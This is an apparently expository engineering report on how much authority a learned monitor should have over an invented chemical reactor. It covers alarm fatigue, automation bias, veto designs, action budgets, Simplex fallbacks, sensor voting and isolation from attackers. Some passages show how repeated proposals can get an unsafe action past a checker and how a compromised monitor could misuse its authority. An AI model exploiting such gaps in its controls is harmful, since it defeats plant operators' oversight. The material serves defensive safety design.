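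He also cites older nuclear data suggesting that control-room staff have a 90 per cent chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have ten minutes, and a 99 per cent chance if they have forty. If chemical operators are similar, *r* cannot reach 99 per cent for the reactor unless the alert includes the diagnosis.

### Alarm load

All these estimates assume that the operator notices the alert, which becomes less likely when it is one of hundreds. Hospitals have measured this problem most thoroughly. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm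 alarms that the researchers checked, 89 per cent were false.

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly and less often after hearing many alarms that need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed 36 nurses at work. The nurses responded more slowly when, in the previous two hours, they had heard more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so busier periods may explain some of the delay, but the pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue.

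For industrial control rooms, EEMUA Publication 191, a guide to alarm systems, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the first ten minutes after a plant upset, operators should be able to manage up to ten alarms, while more than 100 is excessive.

A real plant can far exceed those figures. HSE's investigation of the July 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds. Such a burst is called an alarm flood. Eleven minutes is also the total time available to the reactor operator, and anyone who spent it acknowledging alarms would have no time to diagnose the problem.

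Alarm floods also tend to come when a response matters most. If a power failure stops the reactor's cooling pump, it probably stops other pumps too, and each one sets off its own alarms. An *r* measured during a quiet period with a single alert would be too high for the accident the monitor is meant to catch.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Operators can also stop paying attention to a monitor that adds very little to their alarm load, if most of its alerts are false. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, 1 per cent of monitored periods, the reactor's monitor sends about one false alert a week, and only about one in a hundred of its alerts is real.

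People respond less to an alarm that is usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If the reactor's operator did the same and responded at random to one alert in a hundred, the alerts would be almost worthless. But the alarms in that experiment were far more reliable, and an operator who can check a flow meter in ten seconds does not have to guess.

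In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task by hand while an imperfect automatic aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students less willing to respond to alerts and to relax when the aid was silent, while misses appeared to affect only their willingness to relax. The greater harm from false alarms is another reason to set the alert threshold above the formula's minimum.

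Frequent false alarms do not always make people respond more slowly or ignore true alarms (the cry-wolf effect). Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 warnings given to working air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond, and there was no sign that they ignored more of the true ones. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

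The controllers' results probably differ from the laboratory results because the controllers were already watching the aircraft and could judge each warning themselves, and because more than half of their warnings were real, which meets the standard Parasuraman and Hancock proposed. The reactor's operator has neither advantage, so the laboratory results are the safer guide for the reactor.

### When people stop checking

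When a monitor is nearly always right, people stop checking it (complacency) or follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes experiments on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, an automatic aid raised the alarm and gave a diagnosis. To check the diagnosis, participants had to click on each reading to see it, so the experimenters knew who had checked. In two earlier studies, 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to trust it.

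In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some people followed the aid even after looking at readings that contradicted it. Some of them discounted the readings, while others seemed not to take them in. Requiring operators to open the relevant display before they approve an action will therefore not catch every mistake.

The participants in the first of these experiments were engineering students, but professionals make similar errors. Manzey and colleagues cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Correct advice from an aid improved the pilots' decisions, but with wrong advice they did worse than pilots who had no aid. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

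In the threshold formula, this kind of trust mostly affects *w*, the chance that an operator trips the plant on a false alarm. An operator who approves every alert has a high *r* but a *w* of 100 per cent, so the monitor is in effect tripping the plant itself, only more slowly. Complacency also leaves nobody looking when the monitor misses a hazard. The formula omits that loss because it only compares the options once a probability is known.

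### Why automation makes the operator's job harder

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that these problems come from how designers divide the work. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the cases that were too hard or too unusual to specify. Because the automatic system handles everything else, the operator gets little practice for those cases.

Manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. An operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect and then struggle to tell whether the plant or the correction caused the problem. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of automated plants could rely on people who had once run them by hand, but later operators would never have had those skills.

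The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond within minutes has no time for that and acts on very little information. At the reactor, the operator has 11 minutes in total, which is less time than this preparation took.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so having people watch the screens continuously is not a solution. Automatic alarms can replace continuous watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer uses more information and more precise criteria than a person can. This limit applies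 strongly to a learned model that combines dozens of readings.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, and it gives no figure for how much reliability a plant loses. Its practical advice depends on how quickly a failure develops. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the plant down by hand. In between, they can respond in time only if they have practised the actions so often on a realistic simulator that they hardly need to think. A shutdown that is simple and cheap should be automatic. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

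### Measuring the response in drills

The best way to find *r* is to send operators realistic alerts and count how often they succeed. For the reactor, a trainer could play a recorded cooling failure through a simulator without warning and time the operator from the alert to the completed action. Bridges counts a correct response as a failure if it comes too late. He notes that drill results may need adjusting because a real emergency is more stressful.

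The drill should include the alarms that would accompany a real failure. If a power cut is a likely cause of cooling loss, the simulator should also produce the alarms from the other equipment that would stop. The drill should also include false alerts, at first to measure *w* and later because people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. These false alerts should be used only in the simulator, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failures were artificially increased.

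A few successful drills are weak evidence of a high *r*. If 20 operators each pass once, the result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an *r* of 86 per cent. Showing that *r* is at least 90 per cent takes 29 successes without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99 per cent takes 299. Testing every operator on every alarm response can require thousands of tests. Bridges gives the example of a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, which makes 2,600 combinations, and suggests testing a random sample instead. He describes a nuclear plant that spends 60 hours a year per operator on demonstrating responses to critical alarms.

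The plant should run some of the drills when staffing is lowest and people are most tired. In a later video study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues estimated that nurses took about 6 minutes to respond to an alarm in the second hour of a shift and 14 minutes in the eighth. In Bridges' calculation, the failure rate rises from 7.9 to about 20 per cent if the operator is as tired as after a twelve-hour day, rather than slightly tired. That would lower the threshold for tripping the reactor from 11 per cent to under 5. A threshold based on the average shift would leave the decision with the night operator too often, so the plant should use the lowest *r* it measures or set a separate threshold for nights.

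An estimate of *r* stops being valid when the alarms change. Retuning the monitor, connecting it to more vessels or lowering its alert threshold changes how many alerts operators receive and how many of those are real. Suppose the company fits the same monitor to 100 similar reactors and sends all the alerts to one control room. The 50 false alerts a year become 5,000, or about 14 a day, and the value of *r* from the first reactor no longer applies. The company should repeat the drills at the new alarm rate and recalculate both thresholds. If the alert threshold changes, so does the alarm rate, and the company has to repeat the process until *r* and the thresholds stop changing.

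## Limiting what the monitor may do

The threshold calculation covers only one action, a trip. A monitor wired into the reactor's controls could also reduce the feed, start the standby cooling pump or restart the batch after a trip. Mistakes are far more serious with some of these actions than with others, so giving the monitor the same authority over all of them would be too permissive for some and too strict for the rest.

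### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe a machine's authority by its place on a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the person works unaided. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if the person approves it, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

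Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, the reactor's monitor could read the sensors and estimate *p* without human help but need approval before adjusting a valve.

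Neither scheme describes the action itself. A monitor that acts and then tells the operator is at level 7, whether it trims the feed by 5 per cent or restarts a hot reactor. The schemes may not predict how people behave, either. In a reply to another human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do.

Dai and colleagues replace the single level with six dimensions: which actions the system can take, how far it can commit the organisation without approval, how fast it acts, how a person can override it, how much each action constrains later ones, and how tight the limits are. A plant can then be strict on one dimension and relaxed on another. The proposal is conceptual and has no supporting experiments.

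A system may also be able to do more than anyone has shown it can do safely. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised people, and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes within a restricted set of actions, but neither had been through a controlled comparison in live service. Engineers can often undo a change to a web service within minutes but can rarely undo a chemical reaction that quickly, so chemical plants have good reason to be at least as cautious.

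### Four questions about each action

For each action, a designer can ask whether it moves the equipment towards a safe state, whether somebody can undo it, how far its effects spread and whether repeating it does harm. For the invented reactor, the answers are:

| Action | Towards a safe state? | Can somebody undo it? | Spread | Effect of repeating it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce feed | Partly | Yes, but the batch takes longer | This batch | Ten cuts of 10 per cent leave 35 per cent of the feed | Act alone, within limits |
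| Start standby pump | Yes, if water flows | Yes | Other vessels on the same water supply | Frequent starts overheat the motor | Act alone, once per event |
| Trip | Yes | No, the batch may be lost | Units downstream | Every trip needs another restart | Act alone above the threshold |
| Restart | No | Not once the reaction runs away | This vessel and anyone near it | Each attempt may release more heat | Person only |

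Filling in such a table requires someone who knows the process, because an action's hazards may not be obvious. For example, if the monitor starts the standby pump when the main pump is already working, the extra water may chill the vessel's contents. The reaction then slows while feed keeps arriving, so unreacted chemical builds up and can react all at once when the vessel warms up. The monitor should therefore reduce the feed whenever it starts the standby pump.

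A restart is also the only action on the list that is never urgent. A tripped reactor loses money but endangers nobody while a person inspects it. The main argument for letting a monitor trip the plant is the need for speed, and that argument does not apply to a restart.

The monitor can take a mild action as well as sending an alert. Suppose that halving the feed costs $2,000 in lost production and slows the heating enough to raise *r*, the chance that the operator stops a real hazard in time, from 90 to 95 per cent. Each extra success replaces a $50 million burst with a $500,000 trip, saving $49.5 million. The cut is therefore worth making when *p* × 0.05 × $49.5 million exceeds $2,000, or when *p* is above 0.08 per cent. A single alarm puts *p* at 0.98 per cent, which is easily enough to justify the cut but far too low to justify a trip. This calculation again leaves out the automatic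 trip. Including it makes the saving a hundred times smaller and raises the threshold to 8 per cent, so after one alarm the monitor should only alert.

### Lists, steps and budgets

Software outside the learned model has to enforce these choices. Dai and colleagues note that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint, so telling a language model never to restart the reactor is not enough.

Vyas and colleagues let their agent choose only from a closed list of actions, with settings confined to fixed ranges and changed in fixed steps. The list also blocks commands to nonexistent equipment that language models sometimes invent. The reactor's monitor might be allowed to move the feed only between 50 and 100 per cent of normal, in steps of 10, with two minutes between steps so that the temperature can respond. Without the wait, the monitor would keep cutting the feed if it detected no immediate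 improvement. But going from 100 to 50 per cent takes five steps, and the four waits between them use eight of the 11 minutes available after the monitor's first report.

An action budget caps the total number of actions the monitor can take per event, for instance at five feed steps and one pump start. Once the monitor has used up its budget, it can only alert or trip.

An action can be on the list and within its range and still not work. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a stirred reactor whose cooling surface slowly fouls until the cooling valve is fully open. An agent might then request a lower temperature, which is a valid number that the cooling can no longer reach. The right response is to reduce the inlet flow. Their checker tests each proposed action in a simulation of the plant. If the action fails, the checker reports to the agent which limit was broken and by how much. After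 a fixed number of failed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. The simulation has to match the plant, because one that assumed a clean cooling surface would approve the useless request.

Limiting retries also reduces the chance that a checker will approve an unsafe proposal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a checker that approves 5 per cent of unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of *k* unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty. The increase is smaller if the checker tends to make the same mistakes each time, but few designers will know whether it does.

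The proposed remedy is for the checker to work out the whole set of safe actions from the sensor readings before it sees any proposal. Repeated proposals from the model then don't raise the risk, provided that the model has no other way to control the valves. The risks of successive decisions still add up, which helps in setting an action budget. If each set has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of including an unsafe action, twenty decisions add at most 2 percentage points to the risk that remains in the fallback.

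Checking cannot make up for missing information. Suppose the reactor's readings are identical in two conditions that need different actions. Wan and colleagues prove that if a checker keeps its risk of approving an unsafe action to 5 per cent, it can be relied on to permit a useful action in that situation no more than 5 per cent of the time. Better software would not help, so the plant needs another sensor.

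### A simple controller in reserve

Checking proposals one at a time suits a monitor that acts rarely. For a learned controller that runs continuously, engineers often use the Simplex design, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, but nobody has to trust it. A simple, safe controller stands by and may do no more than stop the machine. A switch tracks the machine's state and transfers control to the simple controller when that state becomes dangerous.

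This design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the switch and the simple controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of run-time protection as a practical complement to testing, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be fully verified.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a pendulum that a motor balances upright and on a wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they set the boundary for switching by estimating the region of attraction, the set of states from which the simple controller is certain to bring the pole back to balance. The rover's surroundings were too complex for this kind of calculation, so they limited its speed and its distance from obstacles instead. In both cases, falling back to the simple controller prevented faults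 caused by the learned controller.

The reactor's boundary can be expressed as a time limit, because a trip can save the reactor only within 13 minutes of the pump failing. The automatic trip happens at 12 minutes, one minute before the limit.

A cautious boundary restricts the complex controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that this controller has only as much freedom as the region that engineers have certified for the simple one. They enlarge the region by switching between several safe controllers depending on conditions.

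Returning control as soon as the machine re-enters the safe region can also make the machine unstable, because the two controllers may alternate rapidly. A common solution is hysteresis, which means using different limits for taking control and returning it. A simple controller on the reactor might take over at 95°C and return control only below 85°C.

Simplex is easiest to apply to systems that can safely stop. A ventilator's simple controller would have to keep the patient breathing, so engineers would have to verify much more than a shutdown.

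### Adding a trip but not blocking one

The reactor's automatic trip is an independent interlock. Designers usually let a learned monitor add its own trip but not block or reset the interlock, because the monitor's errors combine with the interlock's differently in the two cases.

If the monitor can trip the reactor but can't block the interlock, the reactor shuts down when either of them signals a trip. The interlock fails 1 time in 100, and adding a monitor that never detected anything would leave that rate unchanged. The only harm a bad monitor can do is cause spurious trips. If the monitor can block the interlock, the reactor shuts down only when the interlock signals a trip and the monitor allows it. Suppose the monitor wrongly blocks 5 per cent of genuine trips. The interlock still fails in 1 per cent of cases, and the monitor blocks 5 per cent of the other 99 per cent, so the total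 failure rate is 5.95 per cent, about six times that of the interlock alone.

Resetting a tripped interlock is a step towards a restart, so it needs a person for the same reasons.

Simplicity is another reason to keep the interlock separate, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. An engineer can test a fixed temperature limit thoroughly. If a neural network could overrule that limit, it would become part of the safety function and would need the same level of assurance. According to *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for critical operations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter to safety.

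An interlock can trip in error, and a needless shutdown costs $500,000 and brings the risks of a restart. A monitor that compares dozens of readings may detect that the trip's thermometer has failed, which is the best argument for letting it block a trip. But the plant can deal with a bad thermometer more safely by fitting several and tripping only when enough of them agree.

### Voting among sensors

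A one-out-of-two arrangement trips the reactor if either of two thermometers reads above 105°C. A two-out-of-three arrangement trips it if at least two of three thermometers do. Suppose each thermometer misses 1 in 100 real hazards and reads falsely high in 1 in 1,000 normal batches.

One-out-of-two misses a hazard only if both thermometers miss it, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.01 per cent. But a false reading from either one trips the reactor, so spurious trips double. Two-out-of-three misses a hazard if at least two thermometers miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03 per cent. A spurious trip needs two false readings in the same batch. At 500 batches a year, the results are:

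| Arrangement | Hazards missed (independent) | Spurious trips (independent) | Hazards missed (a tenth shared) | Spurious trips (a tenth shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 1% | 1 in 2 years | 1% | 1 in 2 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1 a year | 0.11% | 1 a year |
| Two-out-of-two | 2% | 1 in 2,000 years | 1.9% | 1 in 20 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 1 in 670 years | 0.12% | 1 in 20 years |

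In the last two columns, a tenth of each thermometer's errors come from a cause that affects all of them, such as a bad calibration reference. These shared errors make one-out-of-two eleven times more likely to miss a hazard. Two-out-of-three then misses almost as few hazards as one-out-of-two and has about a twentieth as many spurious trips. If the sensors are independent, one-out-of-two is better where spurious trips do little harm and a missed hazard would be terrible.

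Voting helps much less when the voters are copies of one learned model. Three copies that read the same sensors will make the same mistake, so voting won't catch it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learned components remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults. According to *GURU*, the main concern about digital controls failing together in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

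A vote can also restrain the monitor without changing the interlock. Suppose the monitor may trip the reactor only when a separate flow meter also shows that the cooling water has stopped. The monitor gives about 50 false alarms a year. If the flow meter reads falsely low in 0.1 per cent of periods, independently of the monitor's errors, both give a false alarm at the same time once in 20 years. If each detects 99 per cent of real cooling losses, both detect 98 per cent of them. When both signal a loss, the probability that the hazard is real is about 91 per cent, just enough to justify a trip at *r* = 0.9 even with the automatic trip as a backup.

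### Human approval and its limits

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person taking part in the decision. They warn that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in.

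The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions mainly because the models are unreliable. A language model can fabricate a plausible but false answer, and it may respond differently to the same input because developers usually build in some randomness. The agencies also worry that automating decisions links actions more tightly and so makes a cascade of failures more likely. Requiring human approval does not remove the problem of fabrication, because a fabricated diagnosis also misleads the person who is supposed to catch the error.

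The agencies give latency as a second reason for keeping a human in the loop, since AI may not meet the strict timing that some equipment needs. This reason is less convincing, because waiting for a person's approval makes a slow model's response even slower. Latency is instead a good reason to leave fast actions to conventional automation.

If the monitor needs approval before it acts, it can only alert people at first, so the result depends on *r*. If a fault leaves three minutes and the operator needs eight, *r* is zero and the monitor will never act in time. CISA uses the word "limit", which leaves room for exceptions. A sensible reading is to require approval for non-urgent actions that are hard to undo or spread widely, and to let the monitor move equipment quickly to a safe state by itself. People still control those quick actions by choosing in advance which actions are allowed and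 at what thresholds. Where the law requires human oversight, the plant may have less choice.

CISA also tells operators to define when the plant should fall back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance drops below a threshold. The existing safety procedures should cover the AI's failures and explain how to bypass or replace it. The reactor's monitor might lose its authority to act, and only send alerts, whenever a sensor stops reporting, the readings fall outside the range of its training data, or an answer takes more than ten seconds.

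The plant also has to be safe after the fallback. Without the monitor, the operator has only seven minutes for a response that takes at least eight, so the reactor depends on its automatic trip and relief valve. The company should decide beforehand whether to keep running in that condition, perhaps at a lower feed rate, or to finish the batch and stop.

### When an attacker controls the monitor

An attacker who takes over a monitor also gains whatever authority it has. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the company's office network through the plant network to the safety system, and the malware was designed to give them complete remote control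 of that system.

The attack failed because of bugs in the malware. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed found the intruders. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) traces the shutdown to a failed check on the controllers' code. If the malware had worked as intended, the attackers could have disabled the shutdown system and left the plant running without it.

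Triton did not involve a learned monitor, but an attacker could take the same route through any monitor that could write to the safety controllers. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, with a one-way gateway for any application that needs their data. The reactor's monitor could then read the interlock's temperature but not change its program, and it could request a trip through a separate wire that carries no other command. An attacker who took over the monitor could cause spurious trips, at $500,000 each, but could not disable the interlock. Since only a person may restart the reactor, the attacker could cause only one trip per restart, and staff could disconnect the monitor after the first unexplained trip.

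That protection is weaker when one monitor serves many reactors. If the company connected the same monitor to 100 reactors, an attacker could trip all of them at once, which would cost $50 million. The company could cap how many reactors the monitor may trip without a person's agreement, and the separate interlocks would still protect the rest.

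## Designing the steps from alert to action

A monitor with authority to trip the reactor can alert people first, give them part of the available time to answer, and trip it only if they don't.

### Designs between alerting and acting

The simplest design adds a recommendation to the alert, such as "start the standby pump", and leaves the work to the operator. Levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level automation scale differ in what silence means. In a consent design (level 5), the monitor needs approval, so silence means no. In a veto design (level 6), it goes ahead at a deadline, so silence means yes. The monitor can also take a partial or reversible step while it waits for an answer, or act first and report afterwards. For the invented reactor, using the response times estimated earlier, the designs need the following:

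| Design | If nobody answers | Time people need | Staffing | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert with a recommendation | Nothing happens | 8 minutes to notice, decide and act | An operator able to carry out the response | A message to the operator |
| Act if approved | Nothing happens | 6 minutes to notice and decide | Somebody with authority to approve | A reply must reach the monitor |
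| Act unless vetoed | The monitor acts at the deadline | Just over 1 minute to notice and check a flow meter | Somebody who can recognise a false alarm | A reply must reach the monitor, and a lost reply causes a trip |
| Partial step while asking | The partial step stays in place | 8 minutes, but the reactor heats more slowly | As for alerting | A message, and a link to the equipment |
| Act, then report | The monitor has already acted | None beforehand | Somebody to inspect and restart | The report can arrive late |

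A consent design saves only the two minutes that the operator would spend starting the pump, so it suits actions that are not urgent. A veto design suits urgent actions that do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary. UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle regulations, says that automatic emergency braking warns the driver, brakes if the driver does not respond, and lets the driver override it at any time by a conscious action such as steering. A wearable defibrillator similarly lets a conscious patient stop a shock.

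The automatic action can itself be dangerous. UNECE's rules for automated lane keeping have the car stop if the driver does not answer a request to take over, but the UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* notes that a car stopping in its lane endangers the traffic behind. BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system*, a British standard, deals with this problem by letting the driver keep the train moving to a safe location after a passenger pulls the alarm. The train stops automatically only at a platform or if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm.

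### What the automatic fallback is worth

Alert-then-act is a veto design in which the monitor alerts people and acts itself if nobody answers by a deadline. To test whether it is worth having, suppose that the probability of a real hazard, *p*, is 0.98 per cent after one alarm. As before, the operator stops 90 per cent of real hazards, and the example excludes the automatic trip and relief valve.

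Alerting alone then costs an average of about $79,000 per alarm. Of this, $49,000 comes from real hazards that the operator fails to stop and $25,000 from trips on false alarms. Tripping at once costs $500,000.

With alert-then-act, every real hazard ends in a trip, whether the operator or the monitor starts it. A false alarm ends in a trip if the operator believes it, which has probability *w*, or if nobody clears it by the deadline, which has probability *u*. The expected cost is

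*a* + *pS* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *u*)*S*

This comes to about $80,000 if *u* is 10 per cent and $55,000 if it is 5 per cent. The fallback therefore pays only if *u* stays below about 10 per cent. In general, it pays when

*u* < *p*(1 − *r*)(*L* − *S*) / [(1 − *p*)*S*]

For this alarm, the limit is about 0.98 × (1 − *r*), so people have to leave false alarms unanswered slightly less often than they fail to stop real hazards. If they miss alarms because they are away from their desks, they will miss true and false ones equally often, and the fallback will roughly break even. The fallback does better when false alarms are easier to clear than real failures are to fix, as they should be at the reactor, where checking the flow meter takes ten seconds.

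The formula also assumes that nobody clears a real alarm by mistake. Each percentage point of such mistakes adds about $4,900 to the average cost. At *u* = 5 per cent, the fallback's $24,000 advantage disappears once operators wrongly clear 4.9 per cent of real alarms. At that point, about half of the operators' failures are wrong dismissals and the rest are silence.

A reliable interlock also removes most of the benefit of the monitor acting on its own. With the automatic trip restored, *u* would have to be below about 0.1 per cent to justify the monitor acting after a single alarm, so it should leave any shutdown to the interlock.

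With the figures assumed earlier, a partial step such as halving the feed while asking lowers the total cost of alerting to about $57,000, without the extra spurious trips. The monitor can also halve the feed and then trip at the deadline. If the slower heating allows a longer deadline, and this lowers *u* from 5 to 2 per cent, the combination costs about $43,000.

*u* is much easier to measure than *r* because false alarms are much more common than real ones. Before connecting the monitor to the trip, the plant can count how many false alarms go unanswered. If operators clear all of the first 29 in time, *u* is below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. It takes about seven months for 29 false alarms to occur.

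### Setting the deadline

A trip can save the reactor up to 13 minutes after the pump fails. The alert comes at two minutes and the operator needs eight, so a deadline nine minutes after the alert leaves the operator one spare minute. If the operator has not acted by then, the monitor trips the reactor at 11 minutes, one minute before the interlock and two minutes before it is too late.

The clock should start when the monitor sends the alert, whether or not anybody has opened it. A fixed nine minutes is too long if the monitor detects the failure late. For example, an alert at five minutes would delay the trip until 14 minutes. The plant can guard against this by having the monitor trip the reactor at the deadline or at 102°C, whichever comes first.

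Every other delay uses part of the same 13 minutes. If one engineer reduces false alarms by making the monitor wait for a second minute of abnormal readings, and another adds a minute for the supervisor to confirm, no spare time is left. Rietz (2017) explains in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* that designers are not meant to combine several of the delays that the US fire alarm code permits in one system.

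### The message and who receives it

An alert with a deadline has to include the probable failure, the evidence for it, what the operator should do, what the monitor will do and when, and how to stop that action. The reactor alert might read: "Cooling pump probably stopped. Valve opening but outlet water warming. Check flow meter. If flow is low, start standby pump. Reactor trips at 14:11 unless flow returns or you clear this alarm."

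*Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, offers a detailed model for alerts, developed for ships' bridges. It requires alerts to give the crew enough detail to identify and address the condition, with an explanation available on request. Where practicable, each situation should raise no more than one alert. The sound for an alarm, which needs immediate action, must be impossible to confuse with that for a warning, which needs only attention.

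The warning system on Brisbane's suburban trains sounds the same buzzer before a yellow signal, which means caution, as before a red one, which means stop. A plant that uses one tone for both ordinary alerts and the countdown to an automatic shutdown would repeat the mistake.

If the operator does not respond, the monitor has to call somebody else while there is still time for that person to help. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) sets a timed sequence of alarms in case the officer on watch is asleep or ill. After a quiet period of 3 to 12 minutes, a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody presses the reset button, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, in the quarters of the master or a backup officer after another 15 seconds, and for other crew 90 seconds after that. On larger ships, the last interval can be up to three minutes,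 because the master needs time to reach the bridge. IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft technical standard for these alarms, still refers to the 2002 rules.

Travel and reading time matter at the reactor too. A second operator who needs the full eight minutes has to be called within one minute of the original alert. An operator called later may have time only to clear the alarm or trip the plant.

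The system also has to send the alert. *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025), by Australia's transport safety investigators (ATSB), describes a Brisbane train that ran 64 metres past a red signal in May 2023. The network controller was supposed to be the next safeguard, but the control system had no information on what colour the signal was showing. It treated the signal as clear because the track up to the next signal was empty, and it raised no alarm. The controller learned of the error only when the driver radioed. In a 2018 case that ATSB also describes, the controller received an alarm and told the driver to stop. The train stopped 126 metres before the point where it could have hit another train.

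A person can also pass a decision upwards before the deadline. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for when a small language model should hand a task to a stronger one. If handing over would save no further work, the small model should do it when its own chance of being right is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. When an error costs $50 million, γ/*L* is tiny, so a junior operator should hand over to anyone more likely to be right, provided there is time. But the rule depends on an accurate estimate of one's own competence, and Shaikh finds that it fails mainly when the model is confidently wrong. A confident operator will not ask for help, so the monitor should also call the next person automatically after a set time.

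### What counts as an answer

Brisbane's trains brake automatically if the driver does not press a button within three seconds of the buzzer. The button cancels the braking completely, whether or not the driver has looked at the signal. In the 2023 case, the driver had pressed it for 20 cautionary or stop signals since an earlier station. The driver pressed it again for the red signal and later could not remember doing so. The ATSB concluded that a sneezing fit had probably impaired the driver and that the many earlier alerts had probably contributed.

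The design treats one press of a button as proof that the driver has heard the alert, understood it and decided what to do. A monitor can require a separate response for each. IMO distinguishes silencing an alarm from acknowledging it. A silenced alarm normally sounds again if the crew don't acknowledge it within 30 seconds. They must also acknowledge alarms one at a time. For dangers such as collision, the alert sounds only at the station that shows the relevant information.

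In some fire alarm systems, acknowledging a signal delays the general alarm but does not cancel it. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) describes a "positive alarm sequence", which some buildings may use instead of sounding the alarm everywhere at once. Trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal, then 180 seconds to investigate. If they do not reset the system in that time, or if a second detector responds, the general alarm sounds. In an older arrangement called a presignal system, a person may have to sound the general alarm, and Rietz notes that the code sets no time limit for that decision. Both arrangements require official approval.

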